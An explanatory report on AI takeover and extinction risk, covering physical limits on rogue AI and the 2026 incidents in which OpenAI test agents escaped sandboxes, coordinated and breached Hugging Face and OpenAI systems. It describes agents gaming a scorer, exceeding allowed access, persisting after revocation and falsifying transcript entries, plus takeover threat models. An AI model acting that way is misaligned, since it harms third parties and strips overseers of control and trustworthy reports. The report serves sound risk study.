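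The answer was that control does make killing easier, whatever the weapon. A ruler can order one part of a population to kill another, or have a few people build a weapon under a false pretext. An AI that kept control would also have billions of years to use it.

RAND and the Observatory answered different questions. RAND asked how an AI could kill everyone while people were still free to resist, and its work shows that this would be very difficult. The Observatory asked what could happen after resistance had ended. Its reply shows that extinction would then be much easier, but offers little evidence about how hard it would be to end resistance.

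An AI takeover would weaken each of RAND's four requirements. Indifference to human survival could be enough, because nobody could stop a project that happened to make the planet uninhabitable. The AI would already control the important physical systems and would no longer need to hide. If it still depended on human workers, it could make them build the machines that would replace them, so its dependence would protect people only until those machines were finished.

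An AI that could kill everyone after a takeover might still choose not to. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt roughly estimates a 25 per cent chance of literal extinction within 300 years if misaligned AI systems (systems that act flagrantly against their developers' intentions) took over. He attributes about 15 percentage points of this to industrial expansion that destroys the conditions people need to live, about 5 to killing during the takeover, and about 4 to an active wish to kill people.

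Greenblatt expects most takeovers to leave survivors, because keeping people alive would probably delay the AI systems' expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually obtain. Even very slight concern for people might be enough, and he puts the chance that the systems would have at least that much concern at perhaps 85 per cent. One commenter put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Nobody has evidence that could settle the disagreement, and Greenblatt himself calls his notes speculative and "pretty low-effort".

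### When it becomes too late

The death of the last person is a poor deadline for stopping a harmful AI "before extinction", though it is easy to define, because an AI could make extinction unavoidable long before then. Suppose an AI secretly released enough gas to make the Earth uninhabitable within a century, and engineers discovered the release and shut down the AI the next day. Everyone would still be alive, so the engineers would have met the deadline, but the shutdown would not prevent extinction unless they could also remove the gas.

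The same problem arises after a takeover. People might live for centuries under AI systems they could not remove. Under the simple definition it would still not be too late, even though their survival would depend entirely on what those systems did.

A better deadline is the moment after which people can no longer prevent extinction. That moment could come when an attack sets off a fatal process that nobody can reverse, or when AI systems gain power that people cannot take back. Extinction would be certain or nearly certain in the first case. It might never happen in the second, but people would have no control over whether it did.

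Any estimate of the risk depends heavily on whether it counts extinction itself or the loss of people's ability to prevent it. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an AI takeover were 10 per cent. If 25 per cent of takeovers led to extinction, the figure from Redwood Research, the chance of extinction would be 2.5 per cent, while the chance of people losing the ability to prevent it would be the full 10 per cent.

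Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose all meaningful influence over the future and any realistic way of regaining it. The distinction is useful, but both outcomes count as failures when judging whether people stopped an AI in time.

The later deadline is visible, but the moment when prevention becomes impossible may go unnoticed. People might believe they had lost when a counterattack could still succeed, or keep planning one after it no longer could. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that a low estimated chance of recovery does not prove that a loss is permanent. The deadline also depends on what people are able to do. A new way to remove the gas would make the heating scenario survivable for longer, and a working backup for an AI-run electricity grid would give people more time to switch the AI off.

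Humanity might lose its chance to stop harmful AI systems without ever being attacked. The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet* describes the researcher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis, in which many smaller AI-related harms gradually weaken society until one critical event causes an irreversible collapse. Growing reliance on AI could have the same result. Each step could be sensible by itself, and there would be no attack to warn people that they were running out of time.

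## Physical limits on what an AI system can do

An AI system needs hardware, electricity and regular repairs to keep running. It also needs machines or people to carry out its plans in the physical world, and it usually has to run experiments to invent something new. Intelligence does not remove these needs, although it may help a system find ways around them.

Some physical limits could prevent a harmful act, while others only delay it. A delay protects people only if somebody notices the danger and uses the extra time.

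### Computing hardware

AI models run on accelerators, chips that do huge numbers of calculations at once. A model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, have to fit in the accelerators' memory. Large models can now have more than a trillion of them: Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, mention one at Meta with two trillion. For a rogue system with one trillion, the hardware needed to hold a single copy follows from a simple formula:

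accelerators = parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ memory per accelerator, rounded up

| Bytes per parameter | Size of the model | Accelerators with 80 GB | Accelerators with 192 GB |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 2,000 GB | 25 | 11 |
| 1 | 1,000 GB | 13 | 6 |
| ½ | 500 GB | 7 | 3 |

The 80-gigabyte accelerators are Nvidia H100s, which *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports Meta used to train its Llama 3 model. Nvidia's newer Blackwell accelerators hold up to 192 gigabytes and can read their memory at up to 8 terabytes a second, according to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). Storing each parameter in fewer bytes reduces the memory a model takes up but rounds its numbers more coarsely, which can make it somewhat less capable.

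Accelerators often come in servers of eight. At one byte per parameter, a single Blackwell server could hold the whole model with 536 gigabytes of memory left over. The server would fit in a cupboard, though it would be loud and hot. Copying the model to the server over an ordinary one-gigabit connection would take a little over two hours.

One copy can also run many agents at once. They share its parameters, so each adds only the working memory for its task. If an agent needs 5 gigabytes of working memory, about 100 agents would fit on the server.

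The agents would also be fast. To write one more token for every agent, the server has to read the model and all the working memory, about 1.5 terabytes. Its eight accelerators can read up to 64 terabytes a second in total, so it could do this about 40 times a second, and each agent would write perhaps 30 words a second. Real servers are much slower than this limit, but even a tenth of that speed is faster than almost anyone can type.

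Hardware is therefore a weak limit on a single copy. It matters more for a system that needs many copies or is trying to train a successor. Accelerators depend on each other much more in training than in running separate agents, because with the usual training method a single failure stops them all. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a training run on 100,000 accelerators would suffer a failure every 18 minutes and take up to 10 minutes to restart, leaving only 44 per cent of the time for useful work. Their new software method keeps most of the accelerators working during a repair, which raises the figure to 80 per cent without any new chips.

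### Electricity

Suppose the rogue system ran 30,000 agents, about as many as a large company has employees. At 100 agents per server, it would need 300 servers, with 2,400 accelerators in total. If each server drew 20 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the servers would use 6 megawatts, roughly the average consumption of 5,000 American homes.

The figures of 5 gigabytes per agent and 20 kilowatts per server are assumptions, and the result is sensitive to the memory figure. Agents working on long tasks might need 20 gigabytes each, in which case only about 27 would fit on a server and the same population would need about 1,100 servers and 22 megawatts. With 1 gigabyte each, it would need little more than 1 megawatt.

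A new 6-megawatt load would stand out in an office block or on a farm, but much less in a large data centre. Meta's report on Llama 3, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes sudden power swings of tens of megawatts when thousands of accelerators started or stopped work together. The extra load might therefore go unnoticed, but 2,400 accelerators would be about one in seven on a site the size of Meta's, and the owner would probably notice that they were unavailable. The system could avoid detection by renting small amounts of computing power from many companies, if it had the money and nobody checked what the customers were doing.

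Very large populations of AI agents, such as the one Karnofsky imagined, would be far harder to hide. On the assumptions above, even 100 million agents would need a million servers and 20 gigawatts of power, about the output of twenty large nuclear reactors. A population of that size could exist only if people had built the data centres for it and were running it on purpose.

More efficient models would raise the limit by letting the same power support more agents. New power stations would also raise it, but slowly. A small remnant of the system might not need the grid. If solar panels deliver a fifth of their rated power on average, about 100 kilowatts of panels, enough to cover a large barn roof, could run one server with a bank of batteries. But somebody would have to install the panels, and the server would still wear out.

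### Repair and supply chains

Accelerators break often enough that companies training large models keep detailed records. During 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 accelerators, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, one about every three hours. Faulty accelerators caused 148 of them, and faults in the accelerators' main memory caused another 72. Those 220 faults imply a yearly rate of

220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9 per cent

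If nobody repaired or replaced anything, 91 per cent of the working accelerators would keep working each year. After seven years, about half (0.91⁷) would still work.

This calculation assumes that every fault permanently destroys one accelerator, that the failure rate stays the same as the hardware ages, and that the power, cooling and network keep working. Counting every fault as permanent overstates the losses, because many faults disappear after a restart. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that ByteDance detected more than 38,000 explicit failures in three months on 9,600 accelerators, about four per accelerator, and still spent 97 per cent of the time on useful training. The other assumptions understate the losses, because old hardware tends to fail more often and cooling systems need maintenance.

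Other records give very different rates. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a newer training job at Meta. Faults in accelerators or their main memory caused 30 per cent of these interruptions. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month at IBM, where many of the faults required repair by the vendor. The table treats every failure as permanent and assumes eight accelerators per server in Meta's newer job.

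| Record | Lost per year | Time until half are gone |
|---|---:|---:|
| Meta, Llama 3 | 9% | 7 years |
| Meta, newer job | 3% | 22 years |
| IBM, 2% a month | 22% | just under 3 years |
| IBM, 5% a month | 46% | just over 1 year |

The table cannot show which failure rate a rogue system would face, because the systems and definitions of failure differ too much. The 3 per cent figure may be too low, because the newer Meta job also had many faults in the connections between components, some of which involved the accelerators.

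Spare hardware would keep an AI system running for a while as components failed. Cui (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, projected from two and a half years of errors on one research system that operators of larger systems would need 5 to 20 per cent extra capacity to cover failures. At the Llama 3 failure rate, a 20 per cent reserve would last about two years if nobody replenished it. A single Blackwell server could lose two of its eight accelerators and still hold the trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. On average, it would lose a third accelerator in a little under five years.

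If broken accelerators were the only problem, a population of AI systems would shrink over years. Electricity would run out much sooner. Power stations need fuel, operators and repairs, and a grid with nobody running it would probably fail within days or weeks.

Replacing the accelerators would be harder still. The journalist Timothy B. Lee makes this point in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with METR's Ajeya Cotra. He imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down.

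Cotra expects AI to acquire much of this knowledge before any crisis, because chip companies can profit by training AI systems to do their workers' jobs. A capable system could work out the rest by trial and error. Both points seem fair, but a system whose maintainers had just died would have very little time for trial and error.

### Self-sufficiency

RAND listed the ability to keep operating without people among its requirements for AI to cause human extinction. In January 2026, Cotra made a similar idea a milestone for forecasters: an AI population that, together with its chips, power stations, factories and robots, could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

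To meet this standard, AI systems would have to patch software and also use robots to maintain the power supply and buildings, mine quartz pure enough for chips, turn it into silicon wafers and make the chips. As materials ran short, the systems would have to find substitutes. They might also have to cope with pollution from their own factories and with rare events such as geomagnetic storms.

An AI system that killed everyone before it could replace them would not survive for long. If it understood this, and its plans depended on its continued existence, it would have a strong reason to keep people alive until it could replace them.

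An AI system's dependence on people gives it a reason not to kill them, but this deterrent can fail. The system might wrongly believe that it could keep running without people. It might have an aim that it could complete before the power went out, or be following the orders of a person who wanted everyone dead. A system that expected its developers to delete it next week would also lose little if killing everyone caused it to shut down.

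An AI that depends on people has a reason to spare only those it needs. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. Even 50 million would be only about 0.6 per cent of the world's population. Those workers rely on farmers, doctors and many others, so an AI could not safely kill everyone else, but it might survive a catastrophe that killed a large share of them. Cotra also thinks AI systems could plausibly have firm control of the world while people still did essential physical work.

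Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. Lee, who disagrees with Cotra mostly about robots, puts the chance within 20 years below 10 per cent and gives a median of 50 years.

### Robots and factories

Lee has two doubts about humanoid robots. Their hands are much worse than human hands at delicate work, such as picking something up without crushing it. The robots also break down, while a human body can work for decades. A robot whose elbow motor wears out in a week has to go back to the factory, where something has to repair it. He compares them with Starship's delivery robots, which already worked well six years earlier and still aren't everywhere.

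Cotra thinks robots' main weakness is their control software, which AI is improving. Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving agrees. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he points out that industrial arms have exceeded human precision and strength for more than half a century, and that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. Amputees farm and weld with simple two-fingered hooks. If a person can do skilled work through a crude machine, a sufficiently capable AI should be able to as well.

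This is a good reply to Lee's point about hands but does not answer his point about repairs, which Binder's model partly answers. Binder used US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate how fast an economy could grow if robots did all the work and it reinvested its output. The modelled economy doubled roughly every year, and making the robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changed the result. A robot that lasts a tenth as long costs about ten times as much for the same work, so poor durability might not slow growth much either, if other robots could do the repairs.

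The model begins with AI that can do any cognitive job as well as a person. Binder thinks current systems are not close to this. Even with such AI, the existing economy would take several years to convert. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two, while robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

How long self-sufficiency takes also depends on how many robots it requires. Cotra says that manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. If they began at 10,000 and doubled production every year, they would have built about 5 million after nine years, but would need more than 13 years to reach 100 million. Only the smaller number fits Cotra's ten-year forecast. Simpler machines could do many of the jobs, which helps her case, but Lee expects companies to pair those machines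 with people who carry parts, unload trucks and fix breakdowns.

An economy like that could grow very large while still depending on people. Binder notes that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. The last few tasks hardly matter for growth, but they are critical to surviving without people, because a factory that is 99 per cent automated may still stop when the workers who do the remaining 1 per cent are dead.

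### People as hands

An AI system doesn't need robots if it can get people to do its physical work by paying, deceiving or threatening them. Cotra imagines unskilled workers wearing head cameras and earpieces and following an AI's instructions step by step. Lee expects that an AI could run a society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything, if people were willing to put up with it, though he hopes they wouldn't be.

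An attack might need only a handful of people, each of whom might see nothing stranger than a parcel or a routine laboratory order. Running mines, power stations and chip factories would take far more. Lee thinks even a society in which AI directs workers through earpieces would need tens of millions of them, because the jobs are spread across the world. If an AI needs copper from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do whatever the machines can't. Cotra thinks a few thousand people might eventually be enough, alongside millions of robots.

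A plot becomes harder to keep secret as the number of helpers grows. Suppose each helper has an independent 1 per cent chance of noticing something wrong and reporting it. A plot with 100 helpers would go unreported about 37 per cent of the time, and a plot with 1,000 helpers about 0.004 per cent of the time.

That protection largely disappears when the work looks normal. A power-station engineer might keep an AI's data centre running for years simply because it was a paying customer. Human helpers therefore remove much of an AI's need for robots if it is planning a small attack or leaves the economy running, but not if it intends to kill the people helping it.

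### Experiments that take time

Results in chemistry and biology come much more slowly than in games or mathematics. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, points out that good quantum simulations can take days or weeks even on supercomputers. In a laboratory, people still have to order parts, prepare samples, maintain equipment and work out why experiments fail.

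A rough estimate of the delay is

time = rounds of experiment × time per round

If a project needs 50 rounds of experiments and each takes two weeks, it will take almost two years, however quickly the AI thinks between them. More laboratories would let it test more ideas in each round, but cultures would grow no faster and the AI would still have to wait for the results.

Better thinking can reduce the number of rounds of experiments needed. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that much smarter minds could learn from far less evidence than people need. He notes that each bit of information can at best rule out half the probability spread across possible explanations. In principle, 20 perfectly chosen yes-or-no experiments could pick out the right explanation from about a million. Measurements with many possible results could do so with fewer experiments.

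People are nowhere near that bound, so an AI could do much better. But the bound assumes that the right explanation is already among the million and that the experiments work. A contaminated sample or a badly calibrated instrument produces a result that eliminates nothing useful. A marginally superhuman system would probably need fewer experiments than a good research team, but I see no reason to expect it to need almost none.

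Prediction can sometimes replace experiments. The AI system AlphaFold 2 is good at predicting how proteins fold, which Yudkowsky recalls critics doubting even a superintelligence could do. But AlphaFold 2 learned from protein structures that scientists had spent decades measuring, so the same approach will be slower where nobody has collected the measurements yet.

### Biology and nanotechnology

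Yudkowsky argues that an AI might bypass industry entirely by using nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of molecules. In his scenario, a highly capable system emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order. It then bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know they are dealing with an AI to mix the proteins. The mixture forms a tiny factory, which builds machines that Yudkowsky calls "diamondoid bacteria". These run on sunlight, copy themselves using elements from the air, spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment.

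If this worked, it would overcome most of the limits at once. The system would need only one or two helpers and no visible factories, and nanotechnology could build its hardware and power supply afterwards. Yudkowsky presents the scenario as a lower bound on what a sufficiently powerful intelligence could do.

titotal investigated how far scientists had got with the underlying idea. Eric Drexler had proposed factories that assemble materials molecule by molecule, and in the early 2000s a group called the Nanofactory Collaboration set out to build one from diamond-like materials. It hoped to have working commercial factories by 2030. Nearly all of its published work was theoretical.

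One of its papers simulated a seemingly simple step, placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. At this scale, a tool has to bond to the atoms to carry them, then break that bond without pulling them off the surface. In the simulation, the better of two tools failed four times out of five. The calculations also suggested that two loaded tools would stick together if they met. A later paper claimed that a more advanced simulation succeeded every time, but titotal doubts this claim.

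Only one team in the collaboration did experiments. Philip Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham gave up on diamond after ten months, partly because scientists could barely see the surface they were trying to build on. The group then moved to silicon and operated a mechanical switch made of atoms. titotal guesses that molecular factories will take at least 60 years at the current rate of research, if anyone ever builds them.

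Critics replied that the current rate of research is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do. They argued that a patient AI could wait weeks for a simulation, and that millions of AI researchers could try far more approaches than one underfunded collaboration. titotal did consider faster research, but only over about a decade and without an intelligence explosion. The investigation therefore does little to refute Yudkowsky's claim about vastly superhuman systems. It is much better evidence about marginally superhuman ones, which would have to solve these practical problems in real laboratories.

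Some commenters also objected that diamond was only an example, since highly engineered bacteria might do the same job. Living cells show that self-copying molecular machines are possible, and researchers have used DNA to build tiny structures, including one that targeted tumours in mice. But *Grey Goo is Unlikely* points out that anything able to control individual atoms in a chemical reaction would have to be very much like an enzyme. Machines made of enzymes would face many of the same constraints as living things, such as finding food and surviving heat. Supporters of nanotechnology answer that evolution may have missed much tougher designs because it only moves in small steps that are each useful. That is possible, but nobody has shown how to make such a machine.

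Robots grown from living tissue might also provide a workforce, as a reader suggested in a comment on *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay from the research group Forethought. Fruit flies can double their total mass every one to three days, so a kilogram of flies could in theory become a million tonnes in one to three months. They would need at least a million tonnes of food. Growing robots this way would avoid long supply chains for metal and motors but require an enormous one for feed, and designing useful animals would take many rounds of experiment.

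A disease is a much more realistic way for a marginally superhuman system to bypass industry, because it copies itself inside people. But a disease could only kill the people who maintain the system, not replace them, so the system would still have to become self-sufficient. Nanotechnology is important to Yudkowsky's argument because it might both kill those people and replace them.

### How long the limits last

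None of these limits would stop an AI from doing serious damage short of extinction. An AI running on a single server could attack hospital computers or commit a large fraud without robots, factories or experiments.

Physical limits protect better against extinction than against lesser harms, but most of them only cause delay. The value of a delay depends on what people do with it. If a system needs two years to build what it lacks, investigators who discover the danger after six months can stop it, but if people trust the system throughout, they may spend those two years building everything it needs.

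People would have ordinary commercial reasons to remove AI's dependence on them. Cotra expects companies to automate most of AI's supply chain within a couple of years of having the technology, because it would be cheaper and faster. Binder thinks governments could slow the spread of robots but would struggle to stop it, since any country that allowed them would soon become much richer than its rivals. A rogue AI might not have to overcome its dependence on people secretly, because it could wait for them to remove it.

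Cotra wants researchers to map the whole supply chain and track how many people AI systems still need. If that number fell from tens of millions to a few thousand, an AI could survive with a workforce small enough to bribe or coerce, long before robots could do everything.

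## How AI agents that broke into real systems in 2026 were stopped

In 2026, AI agents that were very good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses broke into several computer networks and did real harm before people stopped them. These break-ins are the closest real cases so far to a marginally superhuman system acting against people's wishes.

The best-documented case began inside OpenAI and reached the servers of Hugging Face, a company that much of the AI industry uses to store and share models and datasets.

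### Two months of warnings

Before releasing its models, OpenAI tests how well they can attack software. In one of these tests, ExploitGym, an agent has to use a known weakness in a program to retrieve secret data, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off some of their usual safeguards. It relied instead on running each agent in a sandbox, a sealed virtual computer that was supposed to keep it away from the internet and other agents.

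But the sandboxes shared one service, an internal store from which agents could install software. OpenAI later found that on 12 May, during training, an agent missing a file it needed had left a note in the store asking whether another agent had it. Other agents found the note and added their own. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet.

As early as late May, an internal team saw the messages and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. By then the agents had gained administrator access to the store.

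On 4 July the agents used the store so heavily that it crashed. Responders investigated the next day, found the administrator-level break-in, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the store, which also erased the messages. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and shortly after midnight on 8 July agents were on the internet again.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Its monitoring had worked reasonably well, and some staff knew about the message board. But OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July break-in did not know about the board or understand what it meant. They treated the problem as a flaw in the store and fixed that flaw, but the models still had the same tendencies and soon found another flaw.

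### The attack on Hugging Face

On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help in the rebuilt store. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages.

Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what followed. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never found the board. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part.

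About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed on the internet, and shared them on the board. Early the next morning, agents used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to read confidential data from one of its servers. By that afternoon they could run their own commands on it. OpenAI reports that they then took less than 13 hours to gain administrator access to several clusters of Hugging Face's machines.

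The agents divided up the work without human direction. One of them sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Others persuaded agents with little budget left to try experiments that would probably ruin the persuaded agents' chance of passing the test.

Wijk and colleagues think the group did things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done, even if it ran for a very long time. This supports Karnofsky's argument that copies of a system could be dangerous together even if none of them is brilliant. But the agents also wasted a lot of effort. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some of them blocked each other's work and ignored requests to pause. It is hard to know how much the cooperation helped overall.

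### What the agents wanted

Hugging Face believed that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions, and described the whole intrusion as "an attempt to cheat the evaluation" (Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI gave much the same explanation.

Wijk and colleagues agree that the agents were cheating, but conclude that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They had also read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred from it that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag.

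OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check. The agents could have submitted their flags and passed, and the attack did not raise their scores.

The difference in motive helps predict when such a system would stop. An agent trying to find an answer has no reason to continue once it has one. These agents already had their answers but continued for days because they misjudged how OpenAI would grade them. Some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and looked for credentials and access that might be useful to the group.

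Impossible tasks seem to have started much of this behaviour. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents that worked longer were also more likely to join the board.

In transcripts examined in August, Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined because they expected it to help the group. In one exchange that OpenAI published, an agent paused because it thought it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. These findings contradict early accounts that made the agents seem rather innocent, such as *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), which suggested that they might not even have considered their actions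 to be cheating.

The finding on motive is good evidence, but it relies on reading done by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. The researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they used AI agents running on that model to do most of the reading. They caught it describing the attackers' behaviour too charitably, and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the researchers say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

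### What ended the attack

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 that the investigators ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why. They think something outside the agents' control probably shut them down, because so many stopped together and none had discussed running out of budget. This looks like luck, since OpenAI did not yet know that an attack was under way.

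The remaining agents carried on for another day and a half, taking more credentials and downloading private code, until Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. Its monitoring system uses a language model to sort through security signals, and the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits this system with finding the intrusion.

Hugging Face has not said when the first alert came. On Thursday 16 July, it disclosed that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". The agents had spread through its network over the weekend, so it probably noticed them about two days after they first read its confidential data. The company has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

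Once Hugging Face's staff knew about the attack, they closed the flaws, revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. They first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety rules blocked the work. Forlini identifies these as Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. The staff switched to an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which helped them reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the days it would normally have taken.

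Some of the remaining agents noticed that their credentials no longer worked. One attributed the errors to an overloaded service and decided to wait for it to recover.

Hugging Face had protected its own network but could not switch the agents off because they were running on OpenAI's hardware. The agents continued for six more days and broke further into OpenAI's research network. An automated alert flagged unusual activity there at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37.

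In those five and a half hours, according to OpenAI, agents took control of a research cluster, read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, and created a new administrator account. At 17:34, three minutes before the shutdown began, one agent solved the challenge that OpenAI had actually given it.

OpenAI still had not connected any of this with Hugging Face. On 17 July it had asked the company, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked the credentials because the attacker had used them. OpenAI announced its agents' involvement the following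 day.

Even then, the shutdown was slow. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version that was still running. OpenAI had full control of its own hardware and strong reasons to act quickly, yet it took nine days after making the connection to find the last known version. Finding copies of a system on other people's machines could take far longer.

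### The damage

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials for its databases, cloud accounts and messaging platform. Schneier quotes the company's finding that the agents accessed only five datasets of customer content, apparently related to ExploitGym and a similar test. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data, but had to rebuild the compromised cluster. The agents also used four accounts on outside services.

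The agents did little damage given how much access they had, and their aims seem to explain this better than Hugging Face's defences do. An attacker that wanted to cause harm could have used administrator access to several clusters to destroy data or shut services down. But a Hugging Face employee told Forlini that every destructive command these agents sent to the company's cloud systems was only simulated, because the agents had requested that.

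### The other cases of 2026

AI agents also broke into organisations other than Hugging Face. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cyber tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The public therefore learned of the earliest breach at least three months after it happened. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

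People were also slow to discover an incident at a portal of Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people. It happened in June, but nobody found it until August, and the government received a report only in September.

Britain's AISI found similar behaviour in its own cyber testing, counting 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, although an unsanctioned action can be much less serious than a break-in. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI described incidents involving AISI and the security company Irregular as separate from the Hugging Face attack.

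In another case, an attack needed the maintainer of an open-source project to approve malicious code. The maintainer read the code and rejected it.

The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of cases of misbehaviour across all the major AI companies, and that METR wants companies to log such cases systematically and investigate the worst.

### Discovery was slower than the attacks

The delay before discovery is the easiest thing to compare. The table lists the stages of the OpenAI case separately because different people discovered them at different times.

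| Event | Began | Discovered | Delay |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Agents exchange messages inside OpenAI | 12 May | Late May | About 2 weeks |
| Agents gain administrator access to OpenAI's software store | 26 June | 5 July | 9 days |
| Agents attack OpenAI's research systems again | 9 July | 19 July | 10 days |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | Probably 13 July | About 2 days |
| OpenAI links its agents to Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
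| Medicare portal | June | August | 1 to 3 months |

Once the agents could run commands at Hugging Face, they took less than 13 hours to gain control of several clusters. Every discovery in the table took longer than that. If a system had used its first day inside a network to copy itself elsewhere, even the fastest discovery would have come too late to contain it.

The agents were also far from stealthy. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, or roughly 160 an hour, and most of them failed. Defenders who noticed half of these failures, as in the earlier calculation, would have caught the agents almost at once, but the campaign lasted over four days. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Hugging Face, because the agents took many of these actions on machines that it could not monitor, and a failed command is much less conspicuous than a failed break-in.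 Still, defenders cannot count on an attacker's mistakes to expose it quickly.

Automated monitoring detected the agents at Hugging Face and, eventually, at OpenAI. People then had to interpret the alerts, and delays often arose at this step. The alert of 27 June could have ended the incident two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. By July the agents' carelessness also helped the defenders, because the agents crashed a service that OpenAI needed and left stolen credentials where investigators could find them.

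OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but it is an easy test because the company had already studied the incident in detail and knew what to look for.

### Attempts to keep access and hide

The agents tried to keep their access. They created new administrator accounts, 22 of which OpenAI removed on 20 July, and installed a program on Hugging Face's servers that kept collecting new instructions. When OpenAI erased their message board, they built another within days.

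On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code left over from the earlier break-in and used them to become administrators again. Stopping an agent is therefore not enough, because a later system can use what it leaves behind.

But even with continued access to a network, the agents still depended on OpenAI's computers, and the company could stop them by ending the tests. They seem to have sought access because it might help them pass. A system trying to survive would have had a reason to move its parameters to hardware that OpenAI did not control.

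The agents also falsified some records of their own behaviour. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, where an agent appeared to run one command but had run another. All the examples they found were small experiments, in which the agents wrote about fooling the automated scorer and showed little interest in deceiving human investigators. But the same technique could work against people, and it would be harder to detect if used more carefully.

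### Cases missing from the record

None of these incidents was an attempt at takeover. The Hugging Face agents recklessly pursued a narrow aim, and they openly discussed their plans in messages and reasoning that investigators could later read. People have not yet had to stop a capable system that was deliberately hiding from them.

Most of the known cases also arose in tests, often with safeguards switched off. After the attack, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software from its public products. Ordinary use may therefore produce far fewer break-ins per agent, but it involves many more agents, and customers usually keep worse records than a company running a test.

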